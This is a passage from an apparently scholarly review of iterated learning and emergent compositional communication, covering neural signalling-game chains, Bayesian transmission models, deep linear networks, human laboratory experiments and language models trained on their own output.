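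|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.225 | 0.203 | 0.293 |
| 200 | 0.429 | 0.706 | 0.828 |
| 400 | 0.452 | 0.836 | 0.928 |
| 800 | 0.483 | 0.886 | 0.951 |
| 1,200 | 0.556 | 0.899 | 0.958 |
| 1,500 | 0.575 | 0.935 | 0.961 |
| 2,000 | 0.566 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| 3,000 | 0.494 | 0.929 | 0.956 |
| 5,000 | 0.481 | 0.889 | 0.955 |
| 8,000 | 0.443 | 0.837 | 0.949 |

With one example per step, the best results came after an average of 23 to 31 exposures per message, compared with fewer than two in the shortest imitation phase and 125 in the longest. Success rates are almost the same at 1,500 and 8,000 steps, so the decline in structure in longer imitation phases has little to do with how well the agents communicate.

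The overshoot predicts this rise and fall, but it remains unclear why structure still grew so much with 8,000 steps. Measuring each speaker's similarity just before and just after imitation would show how much of the gain came from copying and how much from the game.

Other research on neural networks has found similar detours. In *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) trained networks to reproduce points that each varied mainly along one axis, such as size or colour, then tested them on a point that combined all the axes. The outputs of deeper networks first moved towards the correct answer for the new combination, then turned towards the training examples with the strongest signal, and finally came back, so the error fell, rose and fell again. Yang and colleagues derived this pattern mathematically for a simple two-layer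 network and confirmed it in an image generator.

In their task, the training data follow a compositional rule, so continued training eventually leads the network back to that rule. A speaker that imitates an irregular code has no such rule to return to, because the irregularities are part of its training data, so stopping early matters more in a chain.

Networks do not always learn regular patterns first, either. *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) studied problems with one dominant rule and some exceptions. Networks could partly learn the exceptions early, forget them as the rule began to dominate, and relearn them later. Children do something similar when they say "went", then "goed", and then "went" again. The networks forgot much more when exceptions were rare, and the effect varied by rule. An imitation phase that ends during this forgetting would strongly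 favour the rule, but one that ends slightly earlier might preserve some exceptions.

### Must structure rise in every generation?

Ren and colleagues' expectation that topographic similarity will not fall along a chain rests on the learning-speed advantage. Let $\bar\rho(D_i)$ be the average similarity of the languages in the data that generation $i$ inherits, and let $\bar\rho_{\text{imitation}}$ and $\bar\rho_{\text{game}}$ be the speaker's average after each phase. The argument has three premises:

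$$\bar\rho_{\text{imitation}} \ge \bar\rho(D_i), \qquad \bar\rho_{\text{game}} = \bar\rho_{\text{imitation}}, \qquad \bar\rho(D_{i+1}) = \bar\rho_{\text{game}}$$

The average can rise only through the inequality for imitation, which Ren and colleagues concede does not strictly follow from the learning-speed advantage. As a fallback, they note that a speaker could train until it copies the data perfectly, which would leave the average unchanged.

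The inequality cannot hold for every code. If the inherited code is perfectly compositional, its similarity is already 1, so an imperfect copy can only match it or score lower. The gains must therefore disappear as similarity approaches 1, and imperfect copying can then start to reduce structure. This may be one reason most chains level off somewhat below 1.

The premise about the game is that playing it filters out ambiguous messages. Since compositional and holistic codes are both unambiguous, the filter should not favour either. But ambiguous codes also have topographic similarity scores, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that removing these codes may change the average. If half-trained speakers produce codes like the one with "aa" for both boxes, some of the codes that the game removes have fairly high scores.

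The game can also make a speaker depart from its code, as happened when Ren and colleagues skipped the listener's separate training. The premise therefore depends on what the listener already knows, a condition missing from the argument.

The premise about saved messages is the safest of the three. It requires only enough data to reflect the speaker's probabilities.

The argument makes it plausible that structure will increase when the code is still irregular, imitation stops at a good time and the listener has learned the code before the game. It does not guarantee an increase under other conditions. Mathematical models with idealised learners can give exact predictions, but those learners are simpler than these networks.

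A small learning preference can still grow in a chain of neural networks. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) reviews a study by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021) of the meanings of words like "most" and "some". These words are monotone: if most children run fast, then most children run. Neural networks learn monotone meanings more easily than non-monotone ones. Carcassi and colleagues started chains from random meanings and ran them for 300 generations of ten simple networks each, varying the number of examples and the length of training. The chains amplified the preference of individual networks, and monotone meanings spread. Iterated learning can therefore favour properties of language other than compositionality, as long as learners prefer them.

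### When the structured code is not the easiest

To find out why their chain had failed with unordered collections of objects, Guo and colleagues trained new speakers and listeners separately on three fixed languages. The first was a compositional code that they designed by hand. The second was a holistic code that they made by randomly shuffling the compositional code's messages. The third came from a pair of agents that had reached 100% success. The researchers averaged ten runs for each combination of language, input format and role.

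The compositional code took the fewest iterations to learn in four of the six combinations of format and role. Speakers that received pictures learned it and the pair's code about equally fast. Listeners that received unordered collections learned the pair's code faster than the compositional one. Unordered collections were also the only format in which the chain had failed, so Guo and colleagues concluded that a chain increases compositionality only if listeners learn the compositional code fastest.

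They regard speakers as less important here because, according to statistical learning theory, speakers should always need the fewest examples to learn a compositional code. However, speakers' learning curves tied when the inputs were pictures, which fits poorly with that view. The conclusion about listeners also rests on three input formats with a single chain each. But that conclusion makes sense in their version of the algorithm, where a new listener learns the code only by playing. If the listener is slow to learn a compositional code, the speaker has time to drift away from it.

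Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, showed that a compositional code can easily lose its advantage. They used objects with two attributes of 31 values each and programmed the speaker to use one of two fixed codes. In the compositional code, each symbol gave the value of one attribute. In the other, the two symbols gave the difference and the sum of the values, modulo 31. An object with the values 5 and 3 would have the message "2, 8", and neither symbol alone reveals either attribute.

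They then varied what the listener had to output. The results for one common type of recurrent network were:

| Listener's output | Passes through the data, compositional code | Passes, mixed code | Held-out accuracy, compositional code | Held-out accuracy, mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two attribute values | 5.3 | 20.1 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Other arithmetic combinations | 30.0 | 26.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
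| The difference and the sum | 20.1 | 5.5 | 0.06 | 0.97 |

Listeners learned the compositional code almost four times as fast when they had to output the attributes, but the advantage reversed almost exactly when they had to output the difference and the sum. With the other combinations, the codes did not differ significantly in learning speed. In another experiment, listeners had to recover the position of a point on a plane. They learned equally well from its two coordinates and from coordinates on a grid rotated by 45 degrees, although each rotated coordinate mixes the original two.

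Networks learn a code quickly when the parts of a message match the parts of the listener's task. Most signalling games reward the listener for identifying attributes, which gives compositional codes an advantage. The advantage may be smaller when the input is an unordered collection of objects, because the network has to count the objects before it can connect a number with a symbol. But the need to count cannot fully explain Guo and colleagues' result, because listeners that received pictures also had to count and still learned the compositional code fastest.

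## Mathematical models of repeated transmission

Imitation, resets and the game all shape the final code in a chain of neural networks, and researchers have struggled to separate their effects in experiments. Mathematical models use learners simple enough for researchers to calculate a chain's eventual outcome. Most of these learners are Bayesian, with preferences expressed as probabilities, but a 2026 model uses linear networks that learn by gradient descent. Of the models below, only one, from 2013, includes permanent pairs.

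### Why a chain of Bayesian learners returns to its prior

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which gives every possible language $h$ a probability $P(h)$ before the learner has heard anything. After observing data $d$, it calculates a new probability for each language, the posterior:

$$P(h\mid d) = \frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}, \qquad P(d)=\sum_h P(d\mid h)\,P(h)$$

The prior covers everything that makes a language easier or harder to adopt, including memory limits and the biases of a general-purpose learning algorithm. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) stress that it need not represent innate knowledge of grammar.

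Suppose that each learner draws a language at random from its posterior and then produces the data for the next learner. Suppose also that the current speaker's language follows the prior. The probability that the next learner adopts language $i$ is then

$$\sum_d P(i\mid d)\sum_j P(d\mid j)P(j) \;=\; \sum_d P(i\mid d)\,P(d) \;=\; \sum_d P(d\mid i)\,P(i) \;=\; P(i)$$

The first step uses the definition of $P(d)$, and the second is Bayes' rule. The third holds because the probabilities of all data sets that language $i$ could produce add up to 1. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. By a standard theorem, the chain also approaches the prior from any starting language, provided that it can eventually get from any language to any other and does not cycle.

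The starting language loses its influence because it reaches later learners only through the data, whereas every new learner applies the prior again. Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages that agree about half of all objects. Each learner hears one utterance, and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. The prior gives the first language a probability of 60%, but the chain starts with a speaker of the second. By their formulas, the probability that a learner adopts the first language is 36%, 50%, 56% and 58% for the next four learners.

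More data would slow this process without changing its outcome. Griffiths and Kalish confirmed this in a world with four meanings and four signals. Compositional languages appeared about half of the time when the prior gave them a total probability of 50%, and rarely when it gave them 1%. Extra examples only made the chain change languages less often. For these learners, the prior determines how often a chain produces compositional languages, regardless of the bottleneck.

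The result also holds for a very large population in which each learner learns from a randomly chosen speaker. The share of people who speak each language then converges to that language's prior probability, as long as no language gives its speakers an advantage.

### Learners who pick the most probable language

The outcome changes if learners always adopt the language with the highest posterior probability instead of drawing one at random. In the two-language example, half of the utterances are about objects on which the languages agree, so they favor neither language. After such an utterance, a learner who draws at random adopts the first language 60% of the time, while a learner who picks the most probable language always adopts it.

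In the long run, a chain of these maximising learners uses the first language 95% of the time, whether the prior for that language is 51%, 60% or 90%. The figure depends on the languages and the noise, and would be 76% if the two languages agreed about only 10% of objects.

Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths (2006), in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, applied this to regularity. Their languages assign each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as verbs belong to different conjugations. A language is fully regular if all the meanings share a class. The prior favoured regularity only weakly, and learners maximised. Adding up the probabilities of the languages of each type gives:

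| | All meanings in one class | Every meaning in its own class |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| Chain, 10 examples per learner | 58% | 0.08% |
| Chain, 6 examples | 70% | 0.03% |
| Chain, 3 examples | 84% | 0% |

Here the bottleneck does affect the outcome, and the fewer examples learners receive, the more the chain amplifies their preference. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) developed the argument in a journal article with the same title. As Kirby summarises their results, learners must have some preference for regularity, but its strength does not affect the languages that emerge. Strong regularity in a language is therefore poor evidence that its learners strongly prefer regularity.

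A chain of learners can also amplify a preference against structure. In Griffiths and Kalish's world with four meanings, maximising learners who received only one or two examples adopted only compositional languages when the prior gave those languages a combined probability of 50%. When the combined probability was 1%, each compositional language was slightly less probable than each other language (0.25% against 0.39%), and the learners never adopted a compositional one.

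Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret gradient descent as a search for the most probable hypothesis, so neural networks may be closer to maximising learners. This would help explain how a modest advantage in learning speed could produce codes as regular as those in Ren and colleagues' chains. But the interpretation fits a speaker that stops training early only loosely, because it has not finished the search.

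Dowman and colleagues call a language fully regular when it has one class for everything. If the classes were messages instead of conjugations, such a language would be degenerate, with the same message for every meaning. A preference for simplicity alone does not lead to compositional codes, so a model of how they arise also needs some pressure to keep meanings distinct.

### A model that crosses chains with pairs

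Smith, Tamariz and Kirby (2013), in *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity*, built a model that varies both the arrival of newcomers and the pressure to avoid ambiguity. It uses the familiar world of four objects and 256 languages. Their learners have a prior that favours compressible languages, meaning those with short descriptions. It rewards a language for reusing messages, and for using the same letter whenever the same attribute value occurs. The formula in their appendix gives these values:

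| Type of language | Number of languages | Prior of each, relative to a holistic language | Share of total prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate | 4 | 384 | 27% |
| Partly degenerate | 228 | 4 to 64 | 71% |
| Compositional | 4 | 16 | 1.1% |
| Unambiguous, one regular letter | 8 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Holistic | 12 | 1 | 0.2% |

Smith and colleagues count only four compositional languages, not eight, because they require the first letter to express the first attribute. Four of their 12 holistic languages, including the one they print as an example, are compositional codes with the letters in the opposite order. They acknowledge this and explain that such a small world leaves little room for languages that are holistic in every respect.

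The pressure to communicate comes from a penalty on ambiguity. The speaker has to single out a target $t$ from three objects. If its language uses the same message for $a$ of the three, the probability of each message $f$ follows

$$P(f\mid t)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\left(\dfrac{1}{a}\right)^{\gamma}(1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } f \text{ is the language's message for } t\\[2mm] \varepsilon/3 & \text{for each of the other three messages}\end{cases}$$

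The error rate $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, and $\gamma$ is 0 (no penalty for ambiguity) or 3. When $\gamma$ is 3, a speaker uses its normal message 95% of the time if that message is unambiguous, 70% if it fits two of the objects and 41% if it fits all three. Speakers of a degenerate language therefore often produce other messages, which give listeners evidence for other languages.

In each generation, both members of a pair learn from the same 20 examples and then interact for 40 rounds, taking turns to speak. The listener finds out which object the speaker meant, adds the message to its memory and draws a new hypothesis from its posterior, which is based on only its latest 80 observations. A hypothesis can mix several languages, although learners expect one to dominate. The 20 messages one member produced become the training examples for the next generation. In a chain, a new pair with empty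 memories receives them. In the other condition, the same two agents continue and retrain on their own output.

All runs started from a holistic language and lasted 100 generations:

| | No penalty on ambiguity | Penalty on ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of new pairs | Degenerate languages dominate (20 runs) | Compositional languages dominate (50 runs) |
| Permanent pair | Not reported | The holistic starting language persists (50 runs) |

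Without the penalty, the chains favoured degenerate languages even more than the prior did. Griffiths and Kalish's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that each learner receives data only from the previous generation, but the two members of a pair also learn from each other. Smith and colleagues say Burkett and Griffiths had predicted this exaggeration in earlier work.

The prior also explains why adding the penalty leads to compositional languages. Compositional languages have only 1.1% of the total prior probability, but 59% of the share assigned to the 24 unambiguous languages. Once the penalty has made ambiguous languages unstable, the preference for simplicity favours compositional languages among the rest.

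Retraining on their own output could have made the permanent pairs less likely to change their language, so Smith and colleagues also ran pairs that trained once on the starting language and then only interacted. The results were highly similar. This control is also relevant to the neural experiments, in which chains get supervised practice that permanent pairs do not. Practice on their own messages did not produce structure in these Bayesian agents. Networks might respond differently, because practice changes their weights even when it contains no new information.

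In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) combined simulations of this kind with laboratory experiments on people and found the same trade-off between simplicity and expressivity.

### How much depends on the holistic start

The permanent pairs did not invent the language they kept, because Smith and colleagues had given it to them. The probabilities in the model show why they kept it. Suppose a learner compares a holistic and a compositional language that have different messages for a blue box. One correct example of the holistic message multiplies the odds in favor of the holistic language by 57 (0.95 divided by 0.05/3), which outweighs the prior's preference of 16 to 1 for the compositional language. Two such examples outweigh the preference of 384 to 1 for a degenerate language.

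A permanent pair soon has 80 observations, or about 20 per object, so the prior hardly matters. New agents in a chain start with about five examples per object, which is usually enough to learn the language correctly. But in about one generation in ten, the 20 examples include some object only once or not at all. The prior or a speaker's mistake can then change the message for that object, and the next pair can't correct the change because it has no memory of the old message.

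By the same reasoning, a permanent pair that started with a compositional language should keep it too. The result is therefore evidence that pairs preserve whichever code they start with, not that they tend toward holistic ones. Without runs that omit the penalty, it is also unclear whether pressure to communicate contributes to this stability, since the accumulated evidence alone might preserve the language.

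The most relevant condition that Smith and colleagues did not simulate is a pair that starts without a language and is penalised for ambiguity. Because the agents' memories would be empty, their first messages would depend on the prior, which favours compositional languages over other unambiguous ones. The existing simulations cannot show whether such a pair would often develop a compositional language or settle on chance early messages and preserve them.

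Neural pairs start in this untested situation, with random weights and no shared code, and Ren and colleagues' pairs gained some structure early in training. The 2013 model therefore better describes a pair that already has a working code than a pair still inventing one.

### Modes in linear networks

The Bayesian models assume a preference for simple languages. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) studies how gradient descent can create this preference. The networks have no nonlinear units, so they can only learn linear mappings, but an exact formula describes them throughout training. The shallow version turns a meaning $x$ into a signal $y$ with one layer of weights, and the deep version uses at least two.

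Both versions learn from the correlations between the features of meanings and the features of signals. For $P$ examples, singular value decomposition breaks the matrix of these correlations into separate parts:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} y_i x_i^{\top} = \sum_{\alpha}\lambda_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top}$$

Each part, called a mode, links a pattern of input features $v_\alpha$ to a pattern of output features $u_\alpha$, and the singular value $\lambda_\alpha$ measures how strongly the two patterns are associated. In an example from Jarvis and colleagues with two plants and two animals, one mode links all four to the property "grow", another links the difference between plants and animals to whether an item has roots or moves, and weaker modes cover what is unique to each item.

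Training does not change the patterns, only the strength $\pi_\alpha$ with which the network has learned each mode. A deep linear network learns these modes one after another, in order of decreasing singular value (review chapter *Neural networks*, 2023).

To study language, Jarvis and colleagues use a family of artificial data sets that builds on *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024). In the version they simulate, there are eight objects, one for each combination of three two-valued features. Each object also has identifying inputs that no other object shares. The signal has two parts that report two of the features, plus a unique name for the object. The compositional part and the names are both present from the start. Their formulas give modes of three kinds:

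| What the mode conveys | $\lambda$ | Input strength $\delta$ | Strength in the first language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two features that the signal reports (two modes) | 1.94 | 2.5 | 0.77 |
| The third feature, which affects only the names (one mode) | 1.12 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| The remaining differences between names (five modes) | 0.87 | 1.5 | 0.58 |

The input strength $\delta$ measures how much the inputs vary along the mode's pattern.

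### The recursion from one generation to the next

Each network starts from small weights, trains for a fixed time $T$ and stops before it has learned everything. It then labels all the objects, and its outputs become the targets for the next network. The strength that a mode reached in generation $G-1$ is therefore the most it can reach in generation $G$. With $\pi_0$ for the initial strength and time measured in units of the learning time constant, a shallow network follows

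$$\pi_G = \pi_{G-1}\left(1-e^{-\delta T}\right)+\pi_0\,e^{-\delta T}$$

and a network with two layers of weights follows

$$\pi_G = \frac{\pi_{G-1}}{1+\left(\dfrac{\pi_{G-1}}{\pi_0}-1\right)e^{-2\delta\,\pi_{G-1}T}}$$

In the shallow network, the speed of learning a mode depends only on $\delta$, a property of the inputs. In the deep network, it also depends on $\pi_{G-1}$, the mode's strength in the previous network's output. The next network learns a weakened mode more slowly, which weakens it further.

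The table gives the results of these formulas for the eight objects, with $\pi_0 = 0.001$. The shallow networks train for $T=1$ and the deep ones for $T=4$, because a deep network's modes barely change at first.

| Mode | Start | Shallow, after 1 | after 5 | after 10 | Deep, after 1 | after 5 | after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported features | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
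| Third feature | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Other name differences | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the shallow chain, the first two kinds of mode both lose 8% in every generation, although one has a much larger singular value. No choice of $T$ can separate them, because they have the same $\delta$. The deep chain loses the third feature and the other name differences within about six generations, while the reported features keep almost their full strength.

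Jarvis and colleagues conclude that, at least in linear networks, iterated learning needs depth to make a language more regular without destroying it. They calculate that the modes separate best with about $1-2\ln\pi_0$ layers, which is roughly 15 for this initial strength $\pi_0$.

The recursion implies a less absolute contrast between shallow and deep chains. A shallow chain with $T=4$ would take about 1,900 generations to lose 99% of the name differences with the smaller $\delta$, but would lose only 8% of the reported features by then. The deep chain also loses everything eventually. Even its strongest modes fall slightly short of their targets in each generation, and with $T=4$ they would collapse after roughly 500 generations. With $T=5$, this would take about 19,000 generations, while the weaker modes would still vanish within about 20. Jarvis and colleagues' proofs treat a mode as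 fully learned once it is within a small tolerance of its target, so they leave out this slow loss.

They compare the decay in shallow networks to Bayesian chains that return to their prior, with the small initial weights as the prior. The comparison fits learners who sample from their posterior better than learners who choose the most probable hypothesis, because the data and the noise also affect where a chain of the latter ends up. Under the same recursion, a chain of deep networks also returns to its initial weights, but so slowly that the compositional part can survive for thousands of generations.

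### Why one well-timed stop is not enough

In the example with eight objects, stopping a single network's training early cannot produce the same result as a chain, even though the network learns regular patterns first. By the time a single deep network has learned 99% of the reported features, it has also learned 60% of the mode for the third feature and 21% of the other name differences. If training stops early enough to keep the third feature's mode below 5%, the network has learned only 23% of the reported features.

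A chain of networks can separate modes that a single network would learn at overlapping times. The first network learns the weaker modes incompletely, so the second has weaker targets for them and learns them more slowly. After enough generations, a network has barely begun to learn the weaker modes by the time it finishes learning the strong ones. Jarvis and colleagues prove that several generations are necessary to guarantee this outcome across data sets, although one network could be enough for a data set whose singular values are very far apart.

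This result partly answers the objection that neural chains benefit only from early stopping, because in the linear model repetition achieves something that stopping a single network at the best time cannot. However, the single network in the proof imitates a fixed language. A fair comparison for Ren and colleagues' chains would be a pair of agents whose training is stopped early, and such a pair invents its own language.

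### What the linear model leaves out

Iterated learning changes the signals, but it does not make the network ignore the inputs that identify individual objects. In the example, even the strong modes draw 60% of their effect from these inputs and only 40% from the shared features. For an object with unfamiliar identifying inputs, the compositional part of the signal would therefore have roughly 40% of its normal strength. The problem shrinks as the number of features increases. With ten two-valued features (1,024 objects), the shared features would account for almost 99% of the effect. Jarvis and colleagues prove that the dependence on identifying inputs disappears as the number of features goes to infinity.

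The networks also pass on a complete set of real-valued outputs, not a sample of discrete messages, so only training time limits what each learner picks up. The next learner can still detect a mode at half strength, which might disappear if the speaker had to choose one letter. Jarvis and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for sampled data, because a learner needs few examples to recover the compositional part, but they have not proved this.

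The model contains no communication game, so agents are not penalized for losing distinctions that a listener would need. Researchers decide which modes count as necessary and choose a training time that preserves them. In the example with eight objects, losing all the weaker modes leaves only four signals, each shared by two objects that differ in the third feature. Compositional signals that encoded every feature would distinguish all eight objects.

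The chain also cannot create a regular pattern that the first language lacks. In the holistic code for four objects, the second letter follows the shape and the first depends on the combination of colour and shape. If each object has one identifying input in addition to its two attributes, the singular value is 1.12 for the second letter and 0.5 for the first. A deep chain that stopped at a suitable time would keep the second letter and lose the first, so the two boxes would share one signal and the two circles another. It would not replace the lost letter with one for colour, whereas Ren and colleagues' networks can develop such a letter when they play the game.

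### What the models imply for trained pairs

The three approaches explain different parts of a neural chain, and each assumes something that another tries to explain.

| Model | Source of the preference for structure | What the next learner receives | What preserves distinctions | Permanent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffiths and Kalish | The prior | A sample of utterances | Nothing beyond the prior and the data | No |
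| Smith and colleagues | A prior for compressible languages | 20 examples | A penalty on ambiguous messages | Yes, with a holistic start |
| Jarvis and colleagues | Gradient descent in deep networks | Real-valued signals for all objects | The choice of training time | No |

The Bayesian convergence proof requires each learner's language to depend only on data from the previous speaker, so it does not apply to a permanent pair, whose agents remember earlier rounds. Smith and colleagues model pairs that do remember, but these pairs train differently from neural ones. Their listeners always find out which object the speaker meant, and their speakers receive no reward for being understood. The model therefore has no counterpart to the co-adaptation that Rita and colleagues measured.

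The codes of Bayesian and neural pairs may also become stable for different reasons. A Bayesian pair keeps its code because most of the evidence it remembers supports that code. A neural pair does not store its observations, and new training can overwrite what it learned. Its code can still persist because no other code earns a higher reward once communication is perfect.

Ren and colleagues compare the pressure for simplicity in the Bayesian work to their speaker network's faster learning of structured codes, and the pressure for expressivity to their listener network's better generalisation. The second comparison is loose, because in the 2013 model the pressure for expressivity acts on speakers, who avoid ambiguous messages whether or not anyone generalises.

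A linear version of a trained pair would be easy to write down. The speaker's weights $W_1$ turn an object into a message of real numbers, and the listener's weights $W_2$ turn the message back into an object. Success depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. If the speaker mixes the parts of its message with any invertible matrix $R$ and the listener undoes the mixing, then

$$\left(W_2R^{-1}\right)\left(RW_1\right)=W_2W_1$$

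The pair performs equally well whether each part of the message expresses one attribute or a mixture of several. Mixing the attributes is the continuous counterpart of shuffling the messages in an unambiguous code. A theory of trained pairs would have to predict which of these codes gradient descent reaches from random weights. Jarvis and colleagues' model does not address this, because its first language is fixed before training begins.

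## Why transmission needs communication as well

The easiest language to learn is a degenerate one, which uses the same message for every meaning. It is useless to a listener, but it survives any bottleneck because a learner can reproduce it from a single example. If a chain favours only what is easy to learn, it should therefore end with this language rather than a compositional one. Smith and colleagues' Bayesian chains did so unless speakers were penalised for ambiguity, and Perkins's networks gave almost every meaning the same message when they never practised decoding.

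### An alien language without listeners

In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2008), Kirby, Cornish and Smith tested this with people. Eighty university students tried to learn an "alien" language of typed labels for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle in black, blue or red that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. The first student in each chain received random labels of two to four syllables.

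Each student saw 14 of the 27 pictures with their labels, six times each, and then typed a label for all 27. The next student learned from a new random selection of 14 of these answers. The students did not have to understand one another. They did not know that the labels came from another person, and many did not notice that the test included new pictures.

The first experiment had four chains of ten students. Copying improved greatly along the chains, and some of the later students reproduced all 27 labels exactly, although they had seen only 14. They could do this because most of the words had disappeared. In one chain, only five words remained by the eighth student. "Tuge" meant anything that moved horizontally, "poi" meant anything that spiralled, and bouncing objects had one word for each shape. All four chains eventually stopped marking colour, and one student told the researchers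 that "color is not important to these aliens".

The languages lost distinctions systematically, because a student can extend a word for all horizontally moving objects to new pictures but has to memorise each use of a word shared by unrelated pictures, and about half of the cases are missing from the training set. The researchers' structure score, which compares a language's topographic similarity with that of randomly shuffled labels, therefore rose while the languages became less informative.

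The only change in the second experiment was a filter on the training set. If several of the 14 pictures had the same label, the researchers kept one at random and removed the others. The students received the same instructions as before and could not know about the filter.

A listener who knows a language perfectly, but receives only the word, can be right about at most one picture per word. The number of words in each chain's last language therefore limits how often such a listener could identify the picture:

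| Chain | Words left, no filter | Highest possible success | Words left, duplicates removed | Highest possible success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7% | 16 | 59% |
| 2 | 4 | 15% | 12 | 44% |
| 3 | 5 | 19% | 12 | 44% |
| 4 | 4 | 15% | 23 | 85% |

With the filter, words developed parts that students could recombine. In one chain, the first letter of the ninth student's words ("n", "l" or "r") gave the colour, the ending ("-ki", "-plo" or "-pilu") gave the motion, and a less regular middle part gave the shape. Only "renana" did not fit. Kirby and colleagues argue that the students' native language cannot explain why only the second experiment produced such words, since both experiments drew on similar students.

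Among the languages that came after the random starting ones, that language was also the only one to distinguish all 27 pictures. The next student reduced its 27 words to 23. The other three chains lost about half of their words. Removing duplicates slowed the loss of distinctions but did not prevent it.

Kirby and colleagues call the filter an "analogue" of the pressure that a need to communicate would create, but it is a rough one. It removes only exact duplicates, so "tupim" and "tupin" would both stay, although a listener could easily confuse them. The filter also reduces the training data when a language is ambiguous. A student whose predecessor used five words would see at most five examples instead of 14 and would have to invent more labels, which may explain some of the extra words in the second experiment.

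### How the game removes ambiguous codes

In neural chains, the game between speaker and listener does the filter's job. Ren and colleagues argue that playing it has the same effect as deleting every message that fails to identify its object from the speaker's data. The strength of this effect depends on the number of candidates. Suppose there are 64 coloured shapes and the listener makes the best possible use of each message. The success rate is then the average number of different messages among the candidates, divided by the number of candidates:

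| Candidates | One message for everything | Colour only (8 messages) | Two objects share a message (63 messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 94% | 99.98% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 7% | 48% | 99.7% |
| 30 | 3% | 27% | 99.3% |

A fully degenerate code always does badly. A code that ignores shape does badly only if there are many candidates, and an isolated overlap hardly affects performance.

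A low success rate is not enough to change the speaker, because failed rounds have no effect and lucky successes strengthen the shared message. The speaker abandons it only if other messages do better. For a given object, let $p_m$ be the probability that the speaker sends message $m$, $R_m$ the success rate of that message, and $\bar R$ the speaker's average success rate. If the speaker keeps a separate score for each message, then apart from the entropy bonus, the expected change in the score of $m$ is proportional to

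$$p_m\left(R_m-\bar R\right)$$

A message therefore gains only if it succeeds more often than average, and the speaker has to try it at least occasionally.

### Speakers that start with a degenerate language

Ren and colleagues tested how much ambiguity the game can remove. In one test, every new speaker learned a fully degenerate language before learning from its predecessor's messages. In a second, more than half of the inherited data also came from a degenerate language. Both chains still reached much higher topographic similarity and held-out accuracy than permanent pairs.

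The formula helps explain why so much bad data doesn't have to ruin the code. Suppose imitation leaves a speaker using the shared message half the time and the object's own message the other half. With 15 candidates, the shared message succeeds about once in 15 rounds. If the listener has already learned the object's own message, that message always succeeds. The average success rate is 0.53, so the expected change is +0.23 for the object's own message and −0.23 for the shared one. One update with a step size of 1 raises the probability of the object's own message from 50% to 61%.

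The stress tests had no chain that skipped the game, so they do not show that ambiguity would have taken over without it. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared chains with and without a communication game, using Bayesian learners in the four-object world. With a similar prior, they found the same contrast as Smith and colleagues. Chains that only imitated became degenerate, while chains that also played the game became compositional, even if they started with a degenerate language.

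The listener in these simulations is a copy of the speaker. In each round, the speaker sends the copy a message for a random object. The speaker afterwards learns only from the rounds in which the copy guessed the object correctly. The pressure against ambiguity can therefore come from a learner's own ability to decode its messages.

In *An iterated learning model of language change* (Bunyan, Bullock and Houghton, 2024), each learner practises without a partner by trying to recover meanings from its own signals, as De Ponte and colleagues' learners do. If two meanings share a signal, the learner cannot recover both. Chains of such learners can develop expressive, compositional and stable languages. A chain needs some pressure to keep meanings recoverable, but this pressure does not have to come from another agent.

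### Language models that learn from their own output

Developers increasingly train language models on text that earlier models wrote. If they do this repeatedly without safeguards, rare words and constructions disappear and the text becomes more uniform, a problem known as model collapse. Ren and colleagues (2024) treat this kind of training as iterated learning, in which a model imitates its predecessor's text and then writes text for its successor. Any ranking, checking or filtering of the text in between corresponds to the communication game.

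They analyse a chain of Bayesian agents that share a prior $P_0$ and always adopt the most probable hypothesis $h$, which could be a language, a rule or a habit of style. If $\mathcal{H}_{\text{eff}}$ is the set of hypotheses that pass the check, the chain moves towards

$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}_{\text{eff}}}P_0(h)$$

although the proof guarantees only a local maximum. Without a check, the chain amplifies whatever the model already prefers. With one, it amplifies the strongest preference that passes.

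Ren and colleagues tested this with language models from 2023 and 2024. A model read eight examples of which objects turned on a light, stated a rule, and generated new examples from it for the next model. In some chains, the model compared its rule with the original eight examples, and in others an external program did so. The researchers counted how many of the original examples the last rule in the chain explained:

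| Model | No check | Model checks itself | External program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, older version | 4.8 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 5.6 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.5 | not reported | 6.5 |

A check prevents unwanted changes only in the qualities it measures. Ren and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama 2 on its own responses, which another model ranked by helpfulness. The responses became more helpful but also kept getting longer. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth.

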